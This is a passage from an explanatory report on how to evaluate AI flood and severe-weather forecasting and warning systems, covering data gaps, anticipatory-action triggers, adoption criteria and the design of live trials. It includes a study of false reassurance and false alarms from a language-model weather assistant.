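The training data come disproportionately from countries that can afford to keep records. The regional collections that Cohen's team specifically thank come from Denmark, Chile, Iceland, Israel, Switzerland and Spain, all high-income countries. An international archive adds rivers elsewhere. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) note in *AIFL*, a paper on ECMWF's own river model, that such models often do worse when they switch from reconstructions of past weather to live forecasts. The team therefore trained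 its model on reconstructed weather and then fine-tuned it on operational forecasts.

Models that work from the weather cannot predict some floods. In August 2026 a glacier collapse in Nepal sent rock, ice and water down a valley, leaving thousands of people dead, injured or missing. Monsoon flood warnings were in place, but the torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered an alert. A headmaster evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert, and Jessop and colleagues report that phone calls from people higher up the valley helped save lives there.

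### An independent check in Mali

*Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) is an evaluation from outside Google, by a team that included researchers from Utrecht University and the Netherlands Red Cross. The team used past forecasts for the Niger and Senegal rivers in Mali to compare Flood Hub with GloFAS, the European Union's physics-based flood system. They counted an alarm when the forecast flow passed a level that the river reaches only once in a set number of years, then looked for a matching flood in river measurements, disaster databases and newspaper articles.

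The two systems showed similar skill in areas that flood often, and both could probably give more than the four days' notice available now. Google's team had found that its model performed much better than GloFAS. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a river's daily flow more closely without detecting more floods. Poor records may also have hidden a real difference, and Kuipers and colleagues warn that the quality of the damage data limits their conclusions.

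For example, suppose a district has 20 floods and two systems each catch 16 of them, but records exist for only a random half of the floods.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 24 | 20 |
| Alarms followed by a flood | 16 | 16 |
| Alarms followed by a recorded flood | 8 | 8 |
| True false alarm ratio | 33% | 20% |
| Measured false alarm ratio | 67% | 60% |

Both systems look much worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks by half. The measured detection rate stays at 80%, because each system detects 8 of the 10 recorded floods. In practice, the measured rate would probably be too high, because people tend to record large floods near towns, which may be easier to forecast.

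Forecasts of rare floods are hard to check even with perfect records. The Google evaluation covered eight years. The chance that a river has at least one 20-year flood in that time is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, so about two-thirds of rivers would have no such flood to test against. Researchers can pool many rivers, but the average may then be good even if the result for one town is bad. They also need a long record to work out how high a 20-year flood is. Google's simulated river flows since 1980 can help. If the model always gives flows 30% too low, a threshold taken from its simulated history will also be 30% too low, so the errors cancel when a forecast is compared with the threshold.

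Google has tried to fill the gap in flood records for its flash flood forecasts by using AI to find past floods in news reports (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*). Floods in places without reporters will still be missing. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes forecasts up to 24 hours ahead for urban areas, where news records of floods should be most complete.

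Sometimes measurements may exist but researchers cannot get them. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* studies Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador, where the researchers obtained no suitable continuous record of the river. They could only test whether their program reproduced another model's output, which they acknowledge does not show skill at predicting the river.

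AI could plausibly improve warnings in poor countries, but none of this work tested that in a working weather service. No published study seems to have compared the warnings of forecasters in a low-income country who used AI forecasts during live weather with those of colleagues who had none. The Mali study comes closest, but it used past forecasts.

### Money released before the flood

In anticipatory action, aid agencies agree in advance what they will do, who will pay, and which forecast or measurement will release the money, so nobody has to hold a meeting or launch an appeal once conditions pass this trigger. In 2025 agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people, according to Global Issues. These figures do not show how many of the expected disasters occurred or how much harm the money prevented.

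Forecasts made months ahead can also prompt action. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes aid agencies using forecasts of the current El Niño to prepare for floods and droughts. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world.

The Mali Red Cross has a trigger for river floods that uses no weather forecast. The national water agency measures the river upstream. When the level passes a set height, the Red Cross estimates how long the water will take to reach each district downstream and starts its response there. This method needs no model or probability, but it gives less than four days' notice because the river rises only after the rain has fallen. Flood Hub or GloFAS could give more notice, but with more false activations.

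Kuipers and colleagues give no costs or past activations for the Mali plan, so the figures below are invented. They assume four damaging floods in 20 years and a cost of $100,000 per activation.

| | Upstream water level, 3 days ahead | River forecast, 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5 | 7 |
| Floods acted on | 4 | 3 |
| Activations in vain | 1 | 4 |
| Damage prevented per flood | $150,000 | $300,000 |
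| Total damage prevented | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Net benefit | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Lowest probability worth acting on | 67% | 33% |

The forecast does more good because a week is long enough to move livestock and grain, even though it misses a flood and is wrong more often than right. The last row uses the cost-loss rule, which divides the $100,000 cost of acting by the damage that acting prevents. The forecast trigger should therefore be a probability of about 33%, provided the probabilities are well calibrated.

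Using both triggers would be better still. Suppose a forecast alarm releases $20,000 to move supplies close to the river, and the upstream water-level trigger releases the remaining $80,000, or the full $100,000 if there was no forecast alarm. If the early start makes the larger saving possible, and the water level's one false alarm comes without a forecast alarm, the total cost falls to $580,000 and the damage prevented rises to $1,050,000. Four of the five false alarms then cost only $20,000 each.

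A programme like this would have trouble proving that its trigger works, because three floods in seven activations over 20 years is too small a record to tell a good trigger from a lucky one. Donors may also lose patience after two consecutive activations without a flood. It helps to publish the expected number of such activations before the first one, and to explain them when they happen. According to Brenda Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

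Funding also has to turn into help that reaches the people who need it. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani struck Madagascar in February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross partly activated its plan. Global Issues reports that some 600 door-to-door visits reached 80,000 to 100,000 people. That is more than 130 people per visit, so most of them must have heard the message some other way. Phone alerts sent to every handset in an area are a cheaper way to cover a whole population. Only 38 countries have a fully working phone alert system, but a draft UN report seen by Jessop and colleagues estimates that extending coverage to every country and maintaining it for three years would cost $500 million. An African Development Bank official told them that Africa alone needs $5–10 billion of extra investment in warning systems.

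### One-person offices in rich countries

Local offices in wealthy countries can have the same shortage of staff. A coordinator who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week. Keeping someone awake and on duty at all times takes at least 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time staff, before holidays and illness. Few small counties can pay for that, but five neighbouring one-person offices could just about manage it by sharing a night rota. The person on duty would need the authority to send alerts for all five counties and a way to wake the other four coordinators.

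Better forecasts do not solve the problem of reaching local officials. During the Kerr County flood of July 2025, forecasters phoned local officials five times without getting through, and an automated flood alarm would have gone to the same phones. More alarms could make things worse for an office that can answer only a few.

The effect of staff shortages at the weather service is harder to judge from that night. Staff at the local forecast office thought their vacant liaison post had made no difference. But such a vacancy may cause harm months before a flood, if nobody checks a county's phone list or rehearses a flood response with its officials, and a log of one night's calls would not show this.

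It is also uncertain whether machine learning can replace lost forecasters. Software that drafts warnings might save time, but in the 2022 NOAA experiment, forecasters with machine-learning guidance looked at more products than those without it. The experiment did not show a time saving that would justify cutting staff.

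## What kind of trial would show that a system is ready for use?

A weather service would have to run a warning system live for at least a year, in offices chosen at random, and record how forecasters and emergency managers used it to show that the system is ready. No published trial seems to have done all of this. Tests on past storms don't involve users. Forecasters in the 2022 NOAA experiment did not issue warnings, and the demonstration of storm plumes had no comparison group.

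### Official criteria for adoption

NOAA publishes criteria for adopting new tools, but the general ones contain no numbers. It rates projects on nine readiness levels, from basic research to routine use. For a project to reach the eighth level, its developers must show that the finished system works as expected in the user's environment, complete the training and documentation, and get the user's approval. In a handbook, NOAA (2022) calls such definitions "simple but minimalist".

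NOAA's testbeds and proving grounds work out the details for each system. *NOAA Testbeds and Proving Grounds* (Davidson, 2018) reports that they complete about 100 tests a year and find about a third of the candidates ready. Their criteria cover measured performance, users' opinions, effects on workflow, usefulness and engineering. These criteria are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from them how many false alarms would make a tornado detector fail.

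The bigger gap in evaluation comes after adoption. Bewley and colleagues found that ten tornado research projects had gone into operation since 2020, but the Weather Service had not measured how any of them affected its performance. Officials said NOAA lacked the expertise to do so. NOAA accepted the recommendation to start measuring these effects, but pointed out that it already holds reviews and meetings with local partners after storms. Those can uncover a serious failure, but they will rarely provide much information about a tool's false alarms on ordinary days.

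Switzerland's weather service, MeteoSwiss, publishes targets for its warnings as a whole, but not for new tools. *How severe weather warnings are prepared* sets a hit rate of at least 85% and a false alarm share of at most 30%, a balance based on MeteoSwiss' long experience with the authorities. The service reports achieving 86% and 20%. American tornado warnings do far worse, but the Swiss figures include hazards such as snow, heat and frost, which are much easier to forecast.

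In summer 2026 MeteoSwiss began using a deep-learning system to warn users of its app about thunderstorms. In *Nowcasting of Thunderstorm Hazards with Deep Learning*, Hamann, Nisi and colleagues (2025) compared their system with the existing one on lead time, spatial accuracy and consistency, and collected forecasters' opinions. Together, these are a better basis for judging readiness than a single score. Swissinfo's *MétéoSwiss adopts AI for thunderstorm warnings* reports the government's statement that the new system reduces false alarms and warns people faster, but gives no figures for either.

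### The steps of a trial

Suppose a weather service wants to know whether a tornado detector would help the forecasters in ten of its offices. It could run the following trial.

1. Choose one user and one decision. Here the user is a forecaster, who decides whether to issue a tornado warning. The service writes down in advance what result would justify adoption, such as a detection rate ten percentage points higher with no more false alarms.
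2. Freeze everything that affects the output, including the program, its thresholds and filters, and the display. If the developers fix a fault, the new version needs its own results.
3. Run the detector silently on live data for some months. Forecasters work as usual without seeing it, and the service compares its alarms with their warnings for the same storms.
4. Draw lots for the order in which the offices start using it. For most of the trial some offices have the detector and others don't, but all of them get it in the end.
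5. Keep every day in the results, including days when nothing happens.
6. Compare systems at the same number of false alarms or warnings.
7. Count outages as failures.
8. Record what users did and when they did it.

It is better to randomize by office than by shift, because a forecaster who has used the detector on Monday may look at storms differently on Tuesday, when it is switched off. With only ten offices, the best ones could still end up in the same group by chance, so the service should also compare each office with its own earlier record.

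Outages matter because a detector that catches 80% of tornadoes while running, but is down for one tornado in ten, catches only 72% overall. Results from the offices that use it should include outage hours, since forecasters who have come to depend on a tool may do worse without it than they did before they had it. NOAA policy supports this by defining operations as "sustained, systematic, reliable, and robust" activities (NOAA, 2016).

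### Comparing systems at the same false alarm rate

A detector can catch more events by raising more alarms, so comparing detection rates is fair only if the false alarms are held equal. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning*. They tested how well their neural networks and simpler statistical models predicted whether a cyclone's winds would strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, using 3,004 cases from 2020 to 2024. They froze the predictions and calculated the test results once.

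| System | Detection rate | False detection rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 68% | 9.5% | 64% |
| Statistical model with 21 inputs | 73% | 25% | 81% |
| Statistical model with 12 inputs | 47% | 9.5% | 72% |

The 21-input model detected the most strengthening cases, but it caught only about 11 more of the 222 than the neural networks did and raised about 430 more false alarms. The 12-input model had the same false detection rate as the neural networks and caught clearly fewer cases.

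Li and colleagues also tried to rebuild a competing system from its published description and code. Their version detected 88–92% of cases, close to the 91% the original developers had reported, but its false detection rate was 47–55%, compared with a reported 9.4%. Checking only the detection rate would not have revealed this difference. The released code differed from the published description and left out the data preparation steps, so it isn't clear where the discrepancy arose. A weather service therefore needs the complete frozen system for its trial, including the data preparation steps.

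To compare systems at the same false-alarm rate in a live trial, the service can set each one's threshold on earlier data. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for two drought detectors. One detected unusual changes in the internal state of a network that forecasts rain, and the other used a standard index of rainfall over three months. They used earlier periods without drought to set both detectors to average one false alarm a year, then ran them on one past drought in each of four regions.

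| Region | Median timing of the new signal | Detection rate, new signal | Detection rate, index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 140 days earlier | 96% | 92% |
| Germany | 50 days earlier | 89% | 94% |
| Turkey | 13 days earlier | 95% | 92% |
| Taiwan | 17 days later | 83% | 77% |

Because the false alarm rates were set equal, a more sensitive setting alone can't explain the 140 days in Texas. But one drought per region is too few to show where the method works. Matching the false alarm rates also depends on the drought-free periods being typical, so a live trial should report the false alarms that actually occurred.

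A county that can respond to only 30 warnings should compare systems at the same number of warnings instead, because correct warnings also count toward that limit. Once forecasters are using a system, the service can't fix the number of warnings they issue, but it can count them. If the offices with the detector catch more tornadoes but also issue many more warnings, the detector may only have made forecasters more willing to warn.

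### Why quiet days belong in the trial

Developers often test on days with storms. *MAG-Net* (2026) evaluates short-range radar forecasts on 122 outbreaks of severe storms, none of them in winter. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) compares an AI model with the Warn-on-Forecast System on about 60 days that meteorologists had picked for their severe-weather potential. Picking days by their potential is better than picking them by what happened, but neither test can show how a system behaves on an ordinary day. McGovern and colleagues partly address this problem by adding marginal days to Extreme Weather Bench.

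A test without quiet cases can miss problems, as an experiment with a chatbot-style assistant shows. For *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) recorded real National Weather Service alerts in October 2026 and replayed them through an assistant built on Claude, a language model. The set included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 quiet cases, which were American locations without one. Fadurudeen varied the assistant's prompt (its standing instructions) and whether it could see the alerts. False reassurance meant describing conditions as calm, or denying any threat, while an alert was in force.

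| What the assistant had | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet case | Moderate or higher alarm on a quiet case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to admit that it can't see them | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alerts, production prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Fadurudeen had tested only the alert cases, the last two versions would have looked equally good. They differed on the quiet cases. With the neutral prompt, the assistant reported a concern for 28 of the 32 places with no active alert, though it rated 27 of the 28 as minor. Still, people who hear about a minor concern every day will probably stop asking.

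Much of the difference came from one sentence in the production prompt, which instructs the assistant to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the alarm rate on quiet cases from 87.5% to 31.3%. A change this small can alter a trial's results, so the service has to freeze the prompt along with the model.

The production version also failed to answer in three of the 69 alert cases. Fadurudeen left these out of the 0% figure but reported them separately, which is good practice because users in those places would have received no guidance. The likely cause was a limit on output length, which the most complicated alerts nearly filled. Such failures happen on the days when people most need an answer, so average uptime would understate the harm.

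The study is small, and zero alarms in 32 quiet cases is still compatible with a true alarm rate of up to about 11%. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to judge its answers for false reassurance. The final categories came after a first round of judging and changed the production version's false-reassurance rate from 9.1% to zero. The alarm figures are less affected by this problem because they use the severity level the assistant gave. All the results come from one model and a few days in October, with hardly any tornado, hurricane or heat alerts.

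### What to report

Users would learn more from a short table than from any single score. The service should fill it in for both current practice and the new system.

| Measure | What it tells a user |
|---|---|
| Warnings per office per month | How often staff will have to respond, especially in the busiest month |
| Area and time under warning | How many people must interrupt what they are doing, and for how long |
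| False alarm ratio | The chance that a response will be in vain |
| Misses by severity | Whether the missed storms were the dangerous ones |
| Spread of lead times | How often there is enough time for a particular action |
| Calibration by region and season | Whether 30% means 30% here, at this time of year |
| Retracted warnings | How often staff will start a response and have to undo it |

The table should include the area and duration of warnings because the false alarm ratio doesn't measure them. Ten warnings that each cover 300 square miles for half an hour total 1,500 square-mile-hours, while ten that each cover 600 square miles for 45 minutes total 4,500. Both sets can have the same false alarm ratio, though the second disrupts three times as much.

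Separating results by tornado strength can change how a service is judged, because weak tornadoes dominate any average. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for EF3 and stronger tornadoes since 2008, even though it has missed the goal overall since 2011. The official average also rises by 30 seconds for each extra minute that a fully warned tornado stays on the ground, even if the warning comes no sooner.

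The spread of lead times matters because each action takes a minimum time. Suppose system A gives 12 minutes' notice of every tornado, while system B gives 24 minutes for half of them and none for the rest. Both average 12 minutes. A school that needs 10 minutes should choose A, and a hospital that needs 20 should choose B. Foo and Chang's results for Turkey are a real example of how an average can hide the spread. The new signal came earlier by a median of 13 days but later by a mean of 92 days, because it came very late at some stations.

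MeteoSwiss can fill in much of such a table automatically. Its forecasters have traditionally checked warnings by hand, which *Insights from the Objective Verification of Weather Warnings* (Bhend, Zeman et al., 2025) describes as slow, subjective and sometimes inconsistent. *Automated Verification of Rain Warnings at MeteoSwiss* (Knirsch, Beusch et al., 2026) instead uses radar and rain gauges to work out, after the event, what the ideal warnings would have been. It then labels every hour in each of 159 regions as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection, with an adjustable tolerance for errors in timing or warning level. It covers all of the service's rain warnings from 2015 to 2025.

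They calculate the ideal warnings in two ways. One picks the best warning for each region separately, which gives a patchy map. The other follows the forecasters' rules, under which a warning must cover at least 1,000 square kilometres and last equally long everywhere. No region is larger than 475 square kilometres, so every warning must include at least three, and even a perfect forecaster will sometimes warn a region that stays dry. The score against the patchy map is more useful to an emergency manager in a single valley because it shows what the valley will experience, though the score against the map that follows the rules is fairer to forecasters.

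### Measuring what people did

Emergency managers' actions are fairly easy to record. The service can ask them to log when they called in staff, sounded sirens or opened a shelter, and it can compare those times with the storm's arrival. For a hospital, the most useful figure might be the share of tornadoes for which it had moved its patients in time, because a detector that gives five more minutes of warning achieves little if the patients are no safer.

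A warning's effect on the public is harder to measure. In *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States*, Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues (2019) propose that the Weather Service judge itself partly on whether people receive warnings, understand them and act on them. They developed questions for a yearly national survey and tested them on 3,000 adults in 2018. People in places with frequent tornado warnings scored higher on receiving and understanding them, which suggests that the questions measure real differences.

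People's stated intentions may not reliably predict what they do. In earlier research reviewed by Ripberger and colleagues, 75–90% of people said they would act on their next tornado warning. After three actual warnings in Oklahoma City, 58%, 79% and 43% said they had acted. Online surveys also miss people without internet access, who tend to be older, poorer and more rural. A national sample of 3,000 averages about 25 people per forecast office, far too few to compare offices directly. The same group estimated local scores in *Exploring Community Differences in Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response* (2020) and found them largely accurate when checked against independent samples, with some unexplained exceptions.

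In a trial, the service could ask people in the warned area the same questions within a few days of each warning, both where the local office uses the new system and where it doesn't. NOAA has moved a little in this direction by proposing, in its reply to Bewley and colleagues, to measure its influence on "informed decision-making." It also offered to test a measure based on deaths, such as deaths per tornado or per mile of tornado track. Informed decisions are the better measure of a new tool, because so few tornadoes kill anyone that deaths would mostly depend on where the worst ones struck.

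### Rare events make live trials slow

The main objection to a live trial is that it may take too long. The United States has about 1,400 reported tornadoes a year and 122 forecast offices, so ten average offices would see about 115 a year. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect, at the 5% significance level), showing a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 70% takes about 350 tornadoes in offices with the detector and 350 in offices without it. A trial in ten offices would therefore take six years. A trial limited to tornadoes of EF3 or stronger, which number about 44 a year, would take 16 years even if every office in the country took part. Outbreaks would lengthen the trial further, because tornadoes from the same storm system are not independent tests. The frozen detector would be badly out of date by the time the trial ended.

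The silent run is much faster because both systems are tested on the same storms. Suppose that out of every 100 tornadoes, the new detector catches 15 that current practice misses and misses 5 that current practice catches. About 155 tornadoes would then be enough to detect the difference, which would take ten offices about 16 months to collect. A live trial can also reject a bad system quickly, since daily false alarms would be obvious within weeks.

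Replaying archived storms provides many more events. The archive must contain the data as they arrived, with their delays and errors, and it must include whole quiet shifts. The storms should also be more recent than the detector's training data and unfamiliar to the forecasters. Fadurudeen's study shows how easily an archive can miss real warnings or include false ones. The Weather Service's public data feed offers mainly current alerts, so Fadurudeen had to record them live, but the computer was asleep 77% of the time and probably missed many short-lived warnings. An early version of the archive also contained ten tsunami warnings that were test messages.

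Another reply is to pool results from many regions. This makes sense if the system works similarly everywhere, which Foo and Chang's results show it may not. Even within Taiwan, their signal came 102 days early in the mountains that supply the reservoirs and 200 days late on the eastern coast. The service could use the pooled result to decide whether a system helps at all, and then look for regions where it does harm. A region with only a few events can't show whether the system does harm there, and the service should say so.

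Simulated exercises can cover disasters too rare to test in a live trial. In 2012 the National Weather Service set up formal readiness evaluations for similar purposes, in a setting that resembles a working forecast office. An exercise can test whether two people on a night shift have time to use a new tool while issuing warnings and answering phones. If it includes the counties, it can also test whether anyone there answers the phone at 3:30 a.m., which mattered more in Kerrville than the river forecast did. An exercise can't measure the false alarm ratio, because the organisers decide how often disasters occur and participants who expect one will be unusually alert.

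These methods answer different parts of the question, so a service doesn't have to wait 16 years. It could use archives and exercises to decide whether to give a system a live trial, spend a year or two on the silent run and the staggered introduction, and then adopt the system provisionally. It would keep filling in the results table and would switch the system off if the results reached a limit agreed in advance, such as a false alarm ratio five points above the old one.
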